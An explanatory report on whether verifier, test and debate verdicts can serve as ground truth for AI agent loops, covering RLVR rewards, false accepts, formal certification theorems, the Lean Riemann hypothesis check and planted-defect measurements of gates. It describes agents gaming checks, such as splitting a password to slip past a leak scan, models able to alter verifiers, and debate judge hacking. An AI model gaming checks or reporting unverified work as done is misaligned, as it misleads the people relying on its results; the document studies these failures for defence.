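# Can verifier and debate verdicts be trusted as ground truth in iterative agent systems?

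## What is a certifying layer, and what can its verdicts be wrong about?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run programs and look things up. Agents mostly work in loops. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a payroll program reads the code, changes a few lines and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that feed inputs to the code and compare its outputs with the expected ones. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. If every test passes, it stops and reports that it has fixed the bug. The certifying layer is the part of the system whose verdict determines whether work counts as done, moves on to the next step or earns a reward. In this example, it consists of the tests. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a piece of work, whether a program, another language model or a person.

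AI companies recommend this arrangement to their customers. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* defines loops as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes much the same cycle, in which the agent plans, edits, runs the tests, observes the results, repairs the failures and repeats. The attraction is that nobody has to watch the agent work. According to Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent Claude Code, without a check that the agent can run, the only signal of completion is that the work looks done, and the user has to notice every mistake.

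### Stopping, selecting and training

The simplest use of a verdict is to end the work. A Claude Code user can ask for the check in the prompt, have a separate evaluator model re-check a stated goal after every turn, or install a script that keeps the agent's turn from ending until the check passes. If the script blocks eight times in a row, Claude Code ends the turn anyway, so the agent can stop without passing the check.

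Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, formalize this arrangement as a loop with a worker that attempts the task, a gate that the worker cannot write to, and a budget. The worker and then the gate run repeatedly until the first pass or until the budget runs out. They prove that no run reaches "done" without a pass from the gate, and that the worker's own claim to have finished has no influence on the outcome. This removes errors caused by an agent's overconfidence about its own work, but the reliability of "done" then depends entirely on the gate. They state explicitly that the theorem guarantees only that a verdict exists, not that the work deserved it.

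A system can also run the agent several times on one task and let a verifier choose which result to keep. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Single runs of the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47% of the tasks. With three complete runs per task, a selector that always picked a successful run when one existed would have reached 82.20%. The same model, acting as judge, reached only 75.85%, at three and a half times the cost of single runs, so it missed many of the successful runs available to it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles, the judge did somewhat better, raising the score from 72.60% to 74.30%, where perfect selection would have given 80.60%. Success in all these figures, including those for perfect selection, is measured by the benchmark's own tests.

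In training, the verdict changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a method in which an automatic check scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. In the usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at one problem and the verifier gives each attempt i a reward r_i of 1 or 0. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the attempt then receives an "advantage" of

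A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the accepted attempts is a real solution and the other passed only because of a gap in the tests, both still get +1.73. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the same point about the whole training objective, which is the average probability of acceptance and doesn't distinguish correct responses from accepted errors, the wrong outputs that the verifier has passed. Imperfect rewards are an old problem in reinforcement learning, but Gupta and Joshi find it new that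 RLVR researchers so often treat the check as exact.

### Kinds of verifier

Roughly from the most mechanical to the least, the verifiers in use are these:

- A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, tests whether every step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic.
- A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
- An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key.
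- A model judge is a language model that reads the work and decides whether it is good enough, often against a written list of criteria.
- A debate judge, either a model or a person, reads an argument between two AI systems and picks the winner.
- A person can review the work directly, by reading it or by using it.

The Qwen Team (2026), who train coding models against several of these verifiers, argue in *The Verification Horizon* that every verifier is only a proxy for what someone wanted. They compare verifiers by how easily they scale, how much of the intention they capture and how well they hold up against a model that is learning to satisfy them. Tests scale well and are fairly robust but cover only a small part of the intention. Model judges also scale well and capture more of it, but a model that keeps getting stronger can exploit them. Expert reviewers do well on capture and robustness,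 but there are far too few of them. The comparison leaves out proof checkers, which are the most rigorous verifiers of a formal statement but don't check whether it was the right statement to prove.

### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

Ground truth is whether the work really does what its user intended, whatever any verifier reports. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, who model a person checking a language model's claims, write it as a map that assigns "true" or "false" to every statement and that neither the person nor the model can query during the review. If anyone could query it, there would be no need for a verifier. A verdict is the verifier's own answer, accept or reject, and it can stand in four relations to the truth:

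| | The work is correct | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | Correct accept: the loop ends with good work | False accept: the loop ends with an accepted error |
| **Verifier rejects** | False reject: the loop retries work that was already good | Correct reject: the loop retries, as it should |

Machine-learning papers usually call a false accept a false positive and a false reject a false negative. Ordinary software tests can easily produce both. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, describes patches that fix the reported case but not the general fault. Tests that cover only the reported case accept these patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) discusses tests that cause false rejects because they require the exact wording of an error message from the original project. An agent that has never seen that wording can fix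 the bug properly and still fail.

Let c = 1 if a piece of work is correct and 0 if not, and let R = 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. A verifier is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so R ≤ c for every possible piece of work. It is complete if it accepts everything correct, so c ≤ R. Neither property implies the other, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Many practical checks are close to complete but not sound, because they test for something that correct work must have but wrong work can have too. For instance, a correct program must compile, but many wrong programs also compile. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks like these, which can reliably show that some answers are bad but not that any answer is good.

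A verdict reduces what may be thousands of lines of code to a single yes or no. This reduction is a faithful abstraction if it keeps every distinction that matters to correctness, so that R = c throughout and the verifier is both sound and complete for the task. The Qwen Team apply the same standard to tests used as rewards, requiring that a pass correspond to success at what the user wanted and not just on the test suite. If the verifier falls short of this standard, a pass has only what one could call validator-relative truth. *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a formal theory of supervised coding agents, includes this limit in its main theorem, where a pass certifies the listed requirements relative to the checker but not every property that correctness might involve.

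Real verifiers are sound and complete only to a degree. Zhang and colleagues therefore set two error levels, δ and γ, and call a review certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Gupta and Joshi likewise define a false-accept rate, the probability that the verifier accepts given that the work is wrong, and a false-reject rate, the probability that it rejects given that the work is correct. Someone relying on a pass needs to know how likely the accepted work is to be wrong, which also depends on how much of the submitted work was correct. Suppose a verifier has both rates at 10%. If 900 of 1,000 patches are correct, it accepts 810 good patches and 10 bad ones, so about 1% of its passes are errors. If only 300 are correct, it accepts 270 good patches and 70 bad ones, so about 21% of its passes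 are errors.

The errors have more than one source. Gupta and Joshi locate four points in a training loop where they enter:

- The answer key or other reference may be wrong or incomplete.
- The software that extracts and normalizes an answer may mangle it, as when a matcher treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different.
- The tests or the judge may be too weak or too strict.
- The model may have enough access to alter the verifier or its surroundings.

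Deciding what "correct" covers is also difficult. If the user wants valid reasoning, not only a right final answer, then accepting a right answer reached through broken steps is a false accept. The Qwen Team raise a similar case in software, where an agent copies the original fix from the internet. The patch works, but the agent has not done the debugging the task was meant to teach.

### Why false accepts are the dangerous kind

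A false accept is harder to notice than a false reject. After a false reject, the test fails and the agent tries again, and if the verifier keeps rejecting good work, the loop uses up its budget and someone investigates. A false accept ends the loop, and as Bhardwaj and colleagues write, "the system reports success, the receipt looks correct, and nothing complains". Nobody has a reason to look again, and the share of tasks completed, which is the figure an operator is most likely to be watching, has gone up.

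The asymmetry carries over to training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that a false accept teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false reject only withholds reward from a good answer. False accepts also don't average out with repetition. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program, and so rewards it, every time the model writes it.

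False rejects still waste computing time. If the tests reject every reasonable patch, all the attempts in a group score 0, so every advantage in the GRPO formula is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. But this waste is visible in the logs.

### Debate and scalable oversight

Some work is too open-ended or too difficult for anyone to specify the right result in advance, so tests and answer keys can't check it. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a typical version in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of one model received opposing statements, one true and one false. Each made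 three arguments of up to 100 words, seeing only the other's arguments from earlier rounds, and the judge then chose a statement. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the model before deciding.

Debate formats vary. Elasky and colleagues have one model propose its own answer and a second choose whether to agree or object, and they use the judge's verdict as a possible reward label for training. Proponents of debate hope that an opponent will expose flaws the judge would have missed alone, and a body of theory supports this hope. The risk is judge hacking, in which the debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases.

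For now, debate is a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that when the overseer is an AI system, nobody has verified that its aims are sound.

### Building on a pass

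A wrong verdict matters more when agents build on each other's accepted work than when it affects a single payroll bug. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, and tests replaced human supervision. Carlini concluded that the verifier has to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem, and warned that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

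Errors also carry forward. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step problem solving, describes a recurring pattern in which the steps after an early mistake are consistent with one another and reinforce it. For example, if each of twenty steps has an independent 2% chance of containing an error that still passes, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%. A system that treats every pass as true would put that chance at 100%. The question is when, if ever, later steps can treat a pass as a fact.

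## Does a pass show that work is correct, or only that the verifier accepts it?

Suppose the agent fixing the payroll program had a one-line specification: pay one and a half times the hourly rate for every hour beyond 40 in a week. The tests check the program's output for three invented employees, and all three results match the expected pay. Someone could make any of three claims about the program, and each claim after the first needs a further assumption.

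| Claim | What it means for the payroll program | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepted the work | The three test employees get the expected pay | None, provided the tests really ran |
| The work meets the written specification | Every possible employee gets the right overtime | No program that gets overtime wrong can pass these tests, and they ran on the current version |
| The work does what was intended | Everyone gets the pay the company owes them | The specification leaves out nothing that matters, such as whether paid holidays count towards the 40 hours |

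A claim only that a verifier accepted the work has validator-relative truth, meaning that it holds by that verifier's standard. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, use this idea in a mathematical model of agents that check one another's work. They split a task into yes-or-no subclaims and count a subclaim as correct if it meets the standard that the system applies to it. For code, this means passing a given check. They explicitly say this does not mean the code is semantically correct, which a finite test suite can't certify. Under this convention, a verifier can fail to answer but can't give a wrong answer.

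The two further steps can be written as inequalities. R still stands for acceptance and c for correctness, and s is 1 if the work meets the specification and 0 if not. For everything an agent could submit, accepted work is sure to meet the specification only if R ≤ s, and work that meets the specification is sure to be what the user intended only if s ≤ c. In practice, both inequalities usually hold for only some share of the work. If 95% of accepted patches meet the specification, and 90% of those do what the user wanted, then at least 85.5% of accepted patches are correct. The true figure could be higher, because a patch that violates a badly written specification may still be what the user wanted.

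Either step can fail without the other. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes a system for re-examining finished agent runs, includes a case in which a benchmark rewarded a program that violated the acceptance condition printed in the task. The system produced a counterexample that anyone could run. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a failure at the later step. An agent has permission to buy something, makes a valid payment, and receives exactly what it ordered from an honest merchant, but it ordered the wrong thing. Checks on the permission, the payment and the delivery would all pass.

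Developers can support the step from acceptance to specification by testing a verifier before relying on it. *Veritas* (2026) describes tests in which a known solution and a harmless variation on it must pass, and an attempt that does nothing must fail. It calls such certification necessary but not sufficient, because it shows only that the verifier can separate the candidates someone thought to build, whereas the inequality R ≤ s covers every candidate an agent could produce. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) is similarly cautious in defining a validation assessment as an agent's belief, based on the evidence it has observed, about whether a criterion holds.

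### What repeated checking proves

An agent rarely meets a whole specification on the first attempt, so it records the requirements it has met as done and continues with the rest. Work that has passed many rounds of checking may still be wrong. Dinu and Zeba prove a theorem about what such rounds establish.

Let Q be a finite set of N requirements, and let S be the set of those that already have a certificate. A fixed validation rule ν(S, r) equals 1 if requirement r can get a certificate given the ones in S, and 0 if it can't. One round of checking applies the operator

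Φ(S) = S ∪ {r in Q : ν(S, r) = 1},

which keeps every existing certificate and adds every new one that the rule allows. For example, let the payroll project have three requirements: the program compiles, the overtime tests pass and the full monthly run succeeds. The rule considers the tests only after compilation has a certificate, and the monthly run only after the tests have one. Starting from the empty set, three rounds add one certificate each, and a fourth changes nothing.

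The process must stop because Φ never removes anything from S. Each round that changes S adds at least one of the N requirements, so there are at most N such rounds, plus a final one to confirm that S has stopped changing. If the rule is also monotone, the process ends at the least fixed point, which is the smallest set that Φ leaves unchanged. Monotone means that adding certificates never makes the rule refuse a requirement it would otherwise certify, so if S ⊆ T and ν(S, r) = 1, then ν(T, r) = 1. Let F be any set with Φ(F) = F. The process starts with the empty set, which lies inside F, and whenever S ⊆ F, monotonicity gives Φ(S) ⊆ Φ(F) = F. Every later set therefore lies inside F, including the final one. Under monotonicity, the order of the checks also doesn't affect the final set, as long as no check is postponed forever.

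The system reports PASS if the final set contains every mandatory requirement. The argument so far doesn't depend on whether the certificates are correct. A rule that immediately certifies everything is monotone, settles after one round and would report PASS for an empty file. A companion result limits the expected number of rounds, but it also holds whether or not the certificates are correct. If each round has at least a probability ε of certifying something new, the expected number of rounds is at most N/ε for N requirements. With ten requirements and a 25% chance of progress, the expected number is at most 40.

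Dinu and Zeba therefore introduce truth as a separate assumption. Every new certificate must rest on valid evidence and be correct for the task, and later steps must not invalidate earlier certificates. It follows by induction that all the certificates are correct. They conclude that PASS certifies the mandatory requirements "relative to the oracle". The oracle is the fixed source of verdicts, such as a test suite, a set of rules or a language model's opinion, and the theorem takes its verdicts as given. Some theories of debate treat human judgement the same way. So the theorem shows how to combine reliable verdicts without losing their reliability, but not how to make unreliable verdicts reliable.

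### Why old passes do not certify repaired work

Dinu and Zeba give a small example with two requirements, a and b, in which monotonicity fails. The rule never certifies a, and it certifies b only if a has no certificate. Starting from the empty set, one round gives {b}. Starting from {a}, the process stays at {a}. The larger starting set therefore leads to a result without b, even though Φ removes nothing in either case. The sets {a}, {b} and {a, b} are all fixed points, but none is contained in both of the others, so there is no least fixed point and the final set depends on the starting set.

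For example, let a be "payroll exports are encrypted", which only a security officer can certify, and let b be "the bank's old software can open the exports", which a test confirms as long as they are unencrypted. If the test runs before the exports are encrypted and the officer signs afterwards, the list of certificates is {a, b}. Both entries record something that happened, but the bank can no longer open the files. An append-only list prevents certificates from being deleted, but it doesn't ensure that the claims they certify stay true.

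Repairs create the same problem because each one edits the same program. Suppose the first version of the payroll fix passes the overtime test but fails the holiday-pay test. The agent rewrites a function that both calculations use, and the second version passes the holiday-pay test but fails the overtime test. The log now contains a pass for every requirement, but neither version met them all. In Dinu and Zeba's words, a union of past successes "is not a current correctness certificate". They require a fresh validation of the final artifact, and they say the retries and score-based selection in their own benchmark do not establish the theorem's assumptions. Rerunning everything at the end often takes little effort with tests, but much more if some of the certificates came from human reviewers.

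A pass can also go out of date when the program stays the same but something around it changes. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this on τ²-bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, by silently undoing a change that an agent had already made. Agents whose actions were checked against policy at each call scored 0.07, because they treated the job as done. The score was 1.00 with a harness (the code around the model that carries out its actions) that tracked the change and notified the agent. Heng also distinguishes changed values, which the verifier has to reread, from changed rules. Rereading may not be enough after a rule changes, because the new rule may depend on something the verifier never read.

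### What a verifier cannot tell apart

Heng's more general result concerns any verifier that reads only a summary of the situation. Let x be a possible state of the world, C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it, and z the summary that the verifier reads. Many states can share one summary. A verifier that never accepts an invalid action can accept only those in

B(z) = the intersection of C(x) over all states x with summary z,

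which means the actions that are valid in every one of those states. The proof is short. The verifier gives the same answer wherever it reads the same summary, so if it accepts an action that is invalid in one of the states, it will accept that action when that state is the real one. It can judge every proposed action correctly only if no two states with different valid actions share a summary. This is the condition for a faithful abstraction, stated in terms of what the verifier reads.

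Heng illustrates the result with a team of agents that may run 20 commands in total. If the harness stores only whether any runs are left, it cannot distinguish 10 left from 1 left. A request for five runs is valid with 10 left but not with 1, so the harness can safely approve only requests for a single run. If it stores the number of runs left, it can determine whether any request is valid.

A similar problem can arise in software when two companies have repositories with identical files and tests, and a patch renames the function `round_pay` in each. The verifier reads the patch, the files and the test results, and every test passes in both repositories. At the first company, nothing else uses the function, so merging the patch is harmless. At the second, a tax-reporting program stored elsewhere calls the function by its old name once a quarter, so merging the patch breaks the tax reports.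 A verifier with only this information will be wrong about the second company if it accepts the patch, so to be safe it has to refuse both merges.

A more intelligent verifier would do no better, because nothing it reads distinguishes correct work from incorrect work. Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams committed, reverted and reapplied changes to a shared setting, and the right answer depended on the last event. A language model solved all 40 when it could see that event. With the event hidden, versions that reasoned for longer, took votes or divided the work into roles scored between 12 and 17, none of them significantly above the one-in-three rate of guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40. The same limit applies to any number of agents that exchange messages without making a new observation.

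The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that passes are usually wrong. If one repository in 200 has a hidden caller, a verifier that accepts every such renaming is right 99.5% of the time, which many companies would accept. They could also give the verifier more to read, such as the results of a search through all the company's other repositories. Heng describes a systematic way to choose what to add. The procedure finds two states that the verifier can't tell apart but that allow different actions, adds whichever piece of information separating them is easiest to obtain, and repeats. If the available information is enough, this produces a verifier that is exact for every state in the model, though it still can't detect a dependency that the model leaves out.

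### How other formal work states the missing premise

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, call the missing premise "validator adequacy". Their system, iCORE, records what a team of agents did, what work remained and what evidence supported each change in the work's status. They call a process "work-sound" if every claim that could affect a decision can be traced back through a finite chain of recorded actions and valid evidence. Updates that are legitimate under the system's rules preserve work soundness, so checking each update separately is enough to establish it for the whole process.

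Work soundness is a property of the records, so it does not by itself show that the result is correct. The validators are adequate for a class of tasks if every output they certify is correct, every failure they certify justifies a rejection, and they can detect every relevant fault in the process. If the validators are adequate, a work-sound process has run to completion, and the final reports account for all the required work, then every "accept" and "reject" is correct. Most of this conclusion follows from the definition of adequacy, which assumes that certified outputs are correct. The proposition is still useful because it separates what record-keeping can provide from what must come from the validators. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that when validators capture only part of the quality of open-ended work, iCORE can expose unsupported steps but does not certify the rest of that quality.

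RAILS is a proposed protocol for deciding whether an AI agent has earned a payment. It ranks evidence by grade, with an agent's own unsupported report at the bottom, receipts from disinterested outside systems higher up, and formal proof at the top. The parties agree on a minimum grade in advance. Its soundness property is that no significant payment instruction goes out on evidence below that grade, which is much weaker than accepting only correct work. Suppose an agent has decided that a $40,000 part meets a buyer's requirements. If the parties have asked for at least an outside receipt, a verifier that relied even partly on the agent's own report cannot vote. But another verifier could misinterpret a genuine receipt and release the money.

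de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list what their soundness property leaves open:

- whether the verifier judged the evidence correctly;
- whether the agent really met its obligation;
- whether those who vouched for the evidence were honest;
- whether the parties chose the right minimum grade.

They also acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. They say the property, like cryptographic soundness, limits what the protocol can be made to output but doesn't rule out false beliefs outside the protocol.

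### The case for treating a pass as the truth

For some tasks, success simply means passing the check. In *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models predict whether a patch will be accepted, meaning that it passes every test on a given list. If someone runs those tests properly and they all pass, the patch is accepted by definition. Whether a formal statement has a proof in a given logic is a similar question, and two companies could write a contract that defines delivery as passing an agreed test suite.

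The critic replies that people rarely want acceptance for its own sake. A maintainer who merges a patch also wants the bug to be gone. Defining the task by its check settles whether the patch is accepted, but not whether the bug is gone.

A more practical argument for relying on a pass is that the alternative is often the agent's own word. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a system that, like Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops, gives no weight to an agent's claim to have finished. A validator may block work only if it reads observable inputs, applies a fixed criterion that can be traced to the specification, and gives the same output whenever it runs on the same state. A pass therefore means the same thing whichever model did the work. This is a good reason to prefer a pass to the agent's opinion, but it doesn't show that the work is correct, since a repeatable test that leaves out paid holidays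 will leave them out every time.

The most general argument is that nobody can find out whether work is correct except through a verifier. Checking one verifier's verdict requires another verifier, such as a larger test suite or an expert, which can also be wrong. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes the same regress for evaluations of AI systems, where establishing an evaluator's limits would require a sharper evaluator with limits of its own. On this view, nobody can apply a standard of correctness that is independent of all verifiers, so a sensible engineer will work with the best verdict available.

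Some verifiers are better than others, even if none is final. The re-examination in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* found a runnable counterexample to a rewarded program, which was enough to show that the reward was a mistake without access to the ultimate truth. If "correct" only meant "accepted by the verifier", a verifier could never be wrong. Yet programmers find and fix faulty tests, which they can do only because they mean something by "correct" other than "passes the current tests". Access to the truth may always be indirect, but the regress of verifiers checking verifiers gives no reason to stop at the one currently in use.

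Finally, outsiders can check a relative claim by recomputing it, which they could not do with the claim "this patch is good." In He and colleagues' system, the model proposes pieces of evidence, and a fixed program decides which to admit and whether they support a verdict. The resulting certificate remains available after the session, so a third party can recompute the verdict without running the model again. As a test, they took certificates from real runs, shuffled the entries into 25 different orders, and got the same decision every time.

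The third party confirms that the program applied its rules correctly to the recorded evidence. The rules, the code that reads the sources and the software that runs the tests all have to be trusted, and He and colleagues exclude defects in any of them from their guarantees. One of their evidence grades, "cited", requires only that a reference point to a real line of code, which may not support the claim attached to it. The grade "witnessed" is stronger because the system has itself reproduced the fault, but a run without a crash doesn't show that the crash can't happen. Auditability is an advantage, but it comes from stating exactly what was checked and by what, so it supports claiming only that the work passed those checks.

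### The case against

The main objection is that specifications leave out what their writers took for granted. Someone asking for an overtime fix wouldn't add that the program shouldn't email everyone's salary to the whole company. A program that sent that email could still satisfy the one-line specification for every possible employee and pass any number of overtime tests. Checking the same requirement more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem. Cai and colleagues write in their survey that no amount of validation can check the parts of a task outside the validator's domain. This objection would hold even if every test were perfect, and defective tests in shipped code are a separate problem.

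Specifications improve over time, which is one reason to trust later passes more than earlier ones. When someone notices an omission, it becomes a new requirement with a new test. But someone outside the loop has to notice it, and by then the system has already accepted work against the incomplete specification.

Their other reply is that the specification may not have missed any intention, because the company may never have decided whether paid holidays count towards the 40 hours. In that case writing the rule down settles the matter, and it makes little sense to say the program violated a wish that nobody had. This reply is right about some cases, so the third claim in the payroll example doesn't always have a definite answer. It doesn't help with the salary email, which everyone at the company would immediately have called wrong.

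The other objection is that calling a pass "true" hides the omission from the people who rely on it. In a slightly altered example from Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, a team of agents checks a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step wrongly equates 2k + 2j with 2(k + j + 1). The agents assigned to steps 3 and 4 give no answer. A joint check of steps 1 to 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are already known to be good, the team correctly locates the flaw in step 3. A second joint check covers steps 1 and 4 and passes, which certifies step 4. A third covers steps 2 to 4 and times out.

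Suppose the check of steps 1 to 3 had wrongly passed. In this model, a pass certifies every step it covers, but a failure identifies the bad step only when all the others are known to be good. The false pass would therefore have certified step 3, and because step 4 was already certified, the team would have reported a flawless proof. If "correct" means whatever the system's own checks accept, this would not count as an error or appear in the system's statistics.

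Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik adopt the convention of validator-relative truth to study how a network recovers when verifiers time out or messages get lost, and they exclude confident wrong verdicts from the theory. They recommend measuring how often verdicts are wrong on a sample with independently established labels, and they restrict the theory to systems where that rate is negligible compared with the reliability required. If wrong verdicts are more common, their main theorems don't apply as they stand. Within these limits, validator-relative truth is a reasonable simplification because it lets engineers work on missing verdicts without first solving the problem of wrong ones.

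The convention is harmless as long as the result keeps the qualifier "according to these tests", but agent systems often drop it. The agent that takes over the payroll program may receive only the word "done". It can't tell that the tests covered three employees and that nobody asked about holidays, so it has no reason to check either before building on the result.

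## How accurate are the verifiers that agents use?

How far a verdict of "done" can be trusted depends on the verifier that gave it. Proof checkers hardly ever accept an invalid proof, but people still have to check that the proof is of the right statement. Scripted checks test exactly the conditions their developers wrote down, yet one carefully measured set accepted almost a quarter of the defects in a new family. Language models can judge work that nobody knows how to check with a fixed program, but even good ones get roughly one verdict in ten wrong.

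### Proof checkers

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Nobody could have read it in a day. Certification nevertheless came the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. The statement lists four conditions, all of which the proof met:

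1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Community members put the statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported file.

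Programs can settle the last three conditions. The first takes people who understand both the mathematics and the language.

Sutherland (2026) logged the mechanical part in more detail in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because Lean lets users add their own, so a file that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would also compile. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in the run matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out altered definitions there.

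In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why one kernel was not enough to check the Riemann hypothesis proof. For many years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantee is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Bug reports don't give a false-accept rate, but for the Riemann hypothesis proof to be invalid, several separately written programs would all have to miss the flaw, including one with a proof of its own soundness.

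What people still have to read is short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation it amounts to this:

Every zero of ζ(s) other than −2, −4, −6, … has real part 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and the excluded even numbers are its "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis is not about. The statement also excludes s = 1, where ζ is undefined, because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input. A reader has to understand details like these. If the exclusions had mistakenly covered every s with a real part other than 1/2, the statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a very short proof of it. The reader also has to inspect the definition of ζ or trust the experts who did, but this is far less work than reading 17 million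 lines.

People do get formal statements wrong. After an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, its author conceded having misunderstood how Lean treats restricted domains. The attempt's central claim was only a definition, which names a statement without proving it, so the file could compile without a proof of the claim. The author meant to replace the definition with a proved lemma in a rebuilt version.

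Bhardwaj and colleagues report a similar case from their own work on agent loops. They had proved that anyone replaying a run's log would detect an edit to an earlier entry. The proof assumed that each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, but for four releases their software didn't write the fingerprints. The proof was correct, and a proof checker would have accepted it, but it didn't apply to the logs the software produced.

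When AI writes the formal statements too, someone has to compare them with the informal originals. In a public thread about one such project (Topaz, Litt and Poiroux, 2025), Poiroux said the team had manually checked the critical Lean statements. A machine-checked proof of the payroll program could cover every possible employee, which no test suite can do, but it would not reveal a gap in the formal overtime rule.

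### Planting defects to measure scripted checks

Few agent tasks come with a formal statement, so the usual verifier is a test suite or a short script. Bhardwaj and colleagues made an unusually thorough attempt to measure how often such checks are wrong. Their catalogue contains 69 loops for legal, financial, clinical, software and other tasks, each with a gate that uses no language model. The gates replace vague requirements with exact ones. For example, prose counts as "readable" if its sentences average at most 25 words, a condition that short nonsense sentences would also meet.

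Their software, which can't report "done" without a pass from the gate, also records every verdict in the run's log. Later entries now carry the fingerprints of earlier ones, so an outsider who has only the run's files can confirm that every step passed and that nobody has changed an earlier entry. The last entry, which holds the final verdict, is the weak point because no later entry carries its fingerprint. Someone able to rewrite the whole file could also recompute all the fingerprints, so an operator who needs protection against this has to keep a copy of the latest one where the run can't reach it. Some systems record no independent verdict. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the documentation of an agent harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026 describes completion as "worker self-declaration".

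One study measured how often a recorded pass is wrong by planting defects in files that a gate, the check on a loop's output, had already accepted. Programs damaged each file in a set way, and the type of damage determined the correct verdict before the gate ran again. The programs also made harmless edits to measure how often gates rejected good files. People who write both the checks and the defects tend to plant defects they already had in mind, so an automatic test stopped the build if the damaging code imported a gate, read its source, treated particular loops differently or launched another program. Five AI agents created a second set of defects. They were told what a loop was for but not shown its gate, and they tried to satisfy the letter of the requirement while defeating its purpose.

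This work exposed 47 defects in gates that had shipped and passed review. In 34 cases a gate accepted bad work, and 14 of those came after a partial fix. In two cases a gate refused good work. In the remaining 11, the gate found a problem but reported that it could not run, so the loop ended with an error instead of letting the agent try again. The agents were good at finding gaps. For example, a scan for leaked passwords missed one that an agent had split into two pieces of text, and a check on confidentiality agreements accepted a document that kept the required heading but negated the obligation under it.

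The measuring software also missed cases. An early version could load only one kind of gate and silently skipped 24 loops. Later, the software marked 84 of the 233 mechanically edited files as "could not run" and left them out of the calculation. The false-accept rate looked perfect because the hard cases were excluded.

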